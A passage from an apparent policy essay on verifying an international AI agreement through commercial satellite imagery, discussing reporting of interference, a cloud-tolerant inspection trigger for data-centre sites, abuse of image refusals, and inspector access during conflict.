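The reporting half of this idea has a partial precedent. In 1982, the Pugwash movement, which brings together scientists from rival countries to discuss arms control, held a meeting in Versailles about the proposed satellite agency. According to Dorn, one of the rules its participants drew up was that the system's operator should be prepared to tell the UN Secretary-General about any outside interference. They did not propose that interference should lead to an inspection. A commercial operator under a secret order might be unable to report interference,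 so an AI agreement would have to place the duty to report on the government that gave the order.

A right to inspect that was triggered by missing pictures would have to allow for cloud. If the inspectorate ordered pictures of 100 sites every week and cloud spoiled one in five, more than 1,000 orders a year would fail. If the right instead required four failures in a row at the same site, cloud would trigger it about seven times a year, assuming each week's weather was independent. Cloudy seasons would trigger it more often, but a radar image could show that a building had not changed much. A four-week gap is also short enough for following construction.

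Deciding whose refusal should count is harder, because the government that blocks the image is often not the one that hosts the site. Planet's withholding would have exposed the United Arab Emirates to inspections because of a request from Washington. A state could also abuse the rule by telling its own companies to refuse images of a rival's data centres and then demanding that inspectors visit them. The trigger should therefore apply only if suppliers in several countries refuse, or if there is evidence that the host asked them to. Both conditions would delay inspections, and the second would again require proof of an informal request, which is difficult to obtain.

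The trigger also depends on inspectors being able to get in. Iran kept the IAEA out of its bombed nuclear sites while the agency could still buy pictures of them, and during a war an inspectorate might not want to send anyone. For those cases, the agreement could require the host to supply dated photographs and electricity records from the site within a few days, and to admit inspectors once the fighting stopped. The inspectorate would have to treat the host's photographs with suspicion, but it could compare them with the last image in its archive and with the building's outline in Sentinel-2 pictures.
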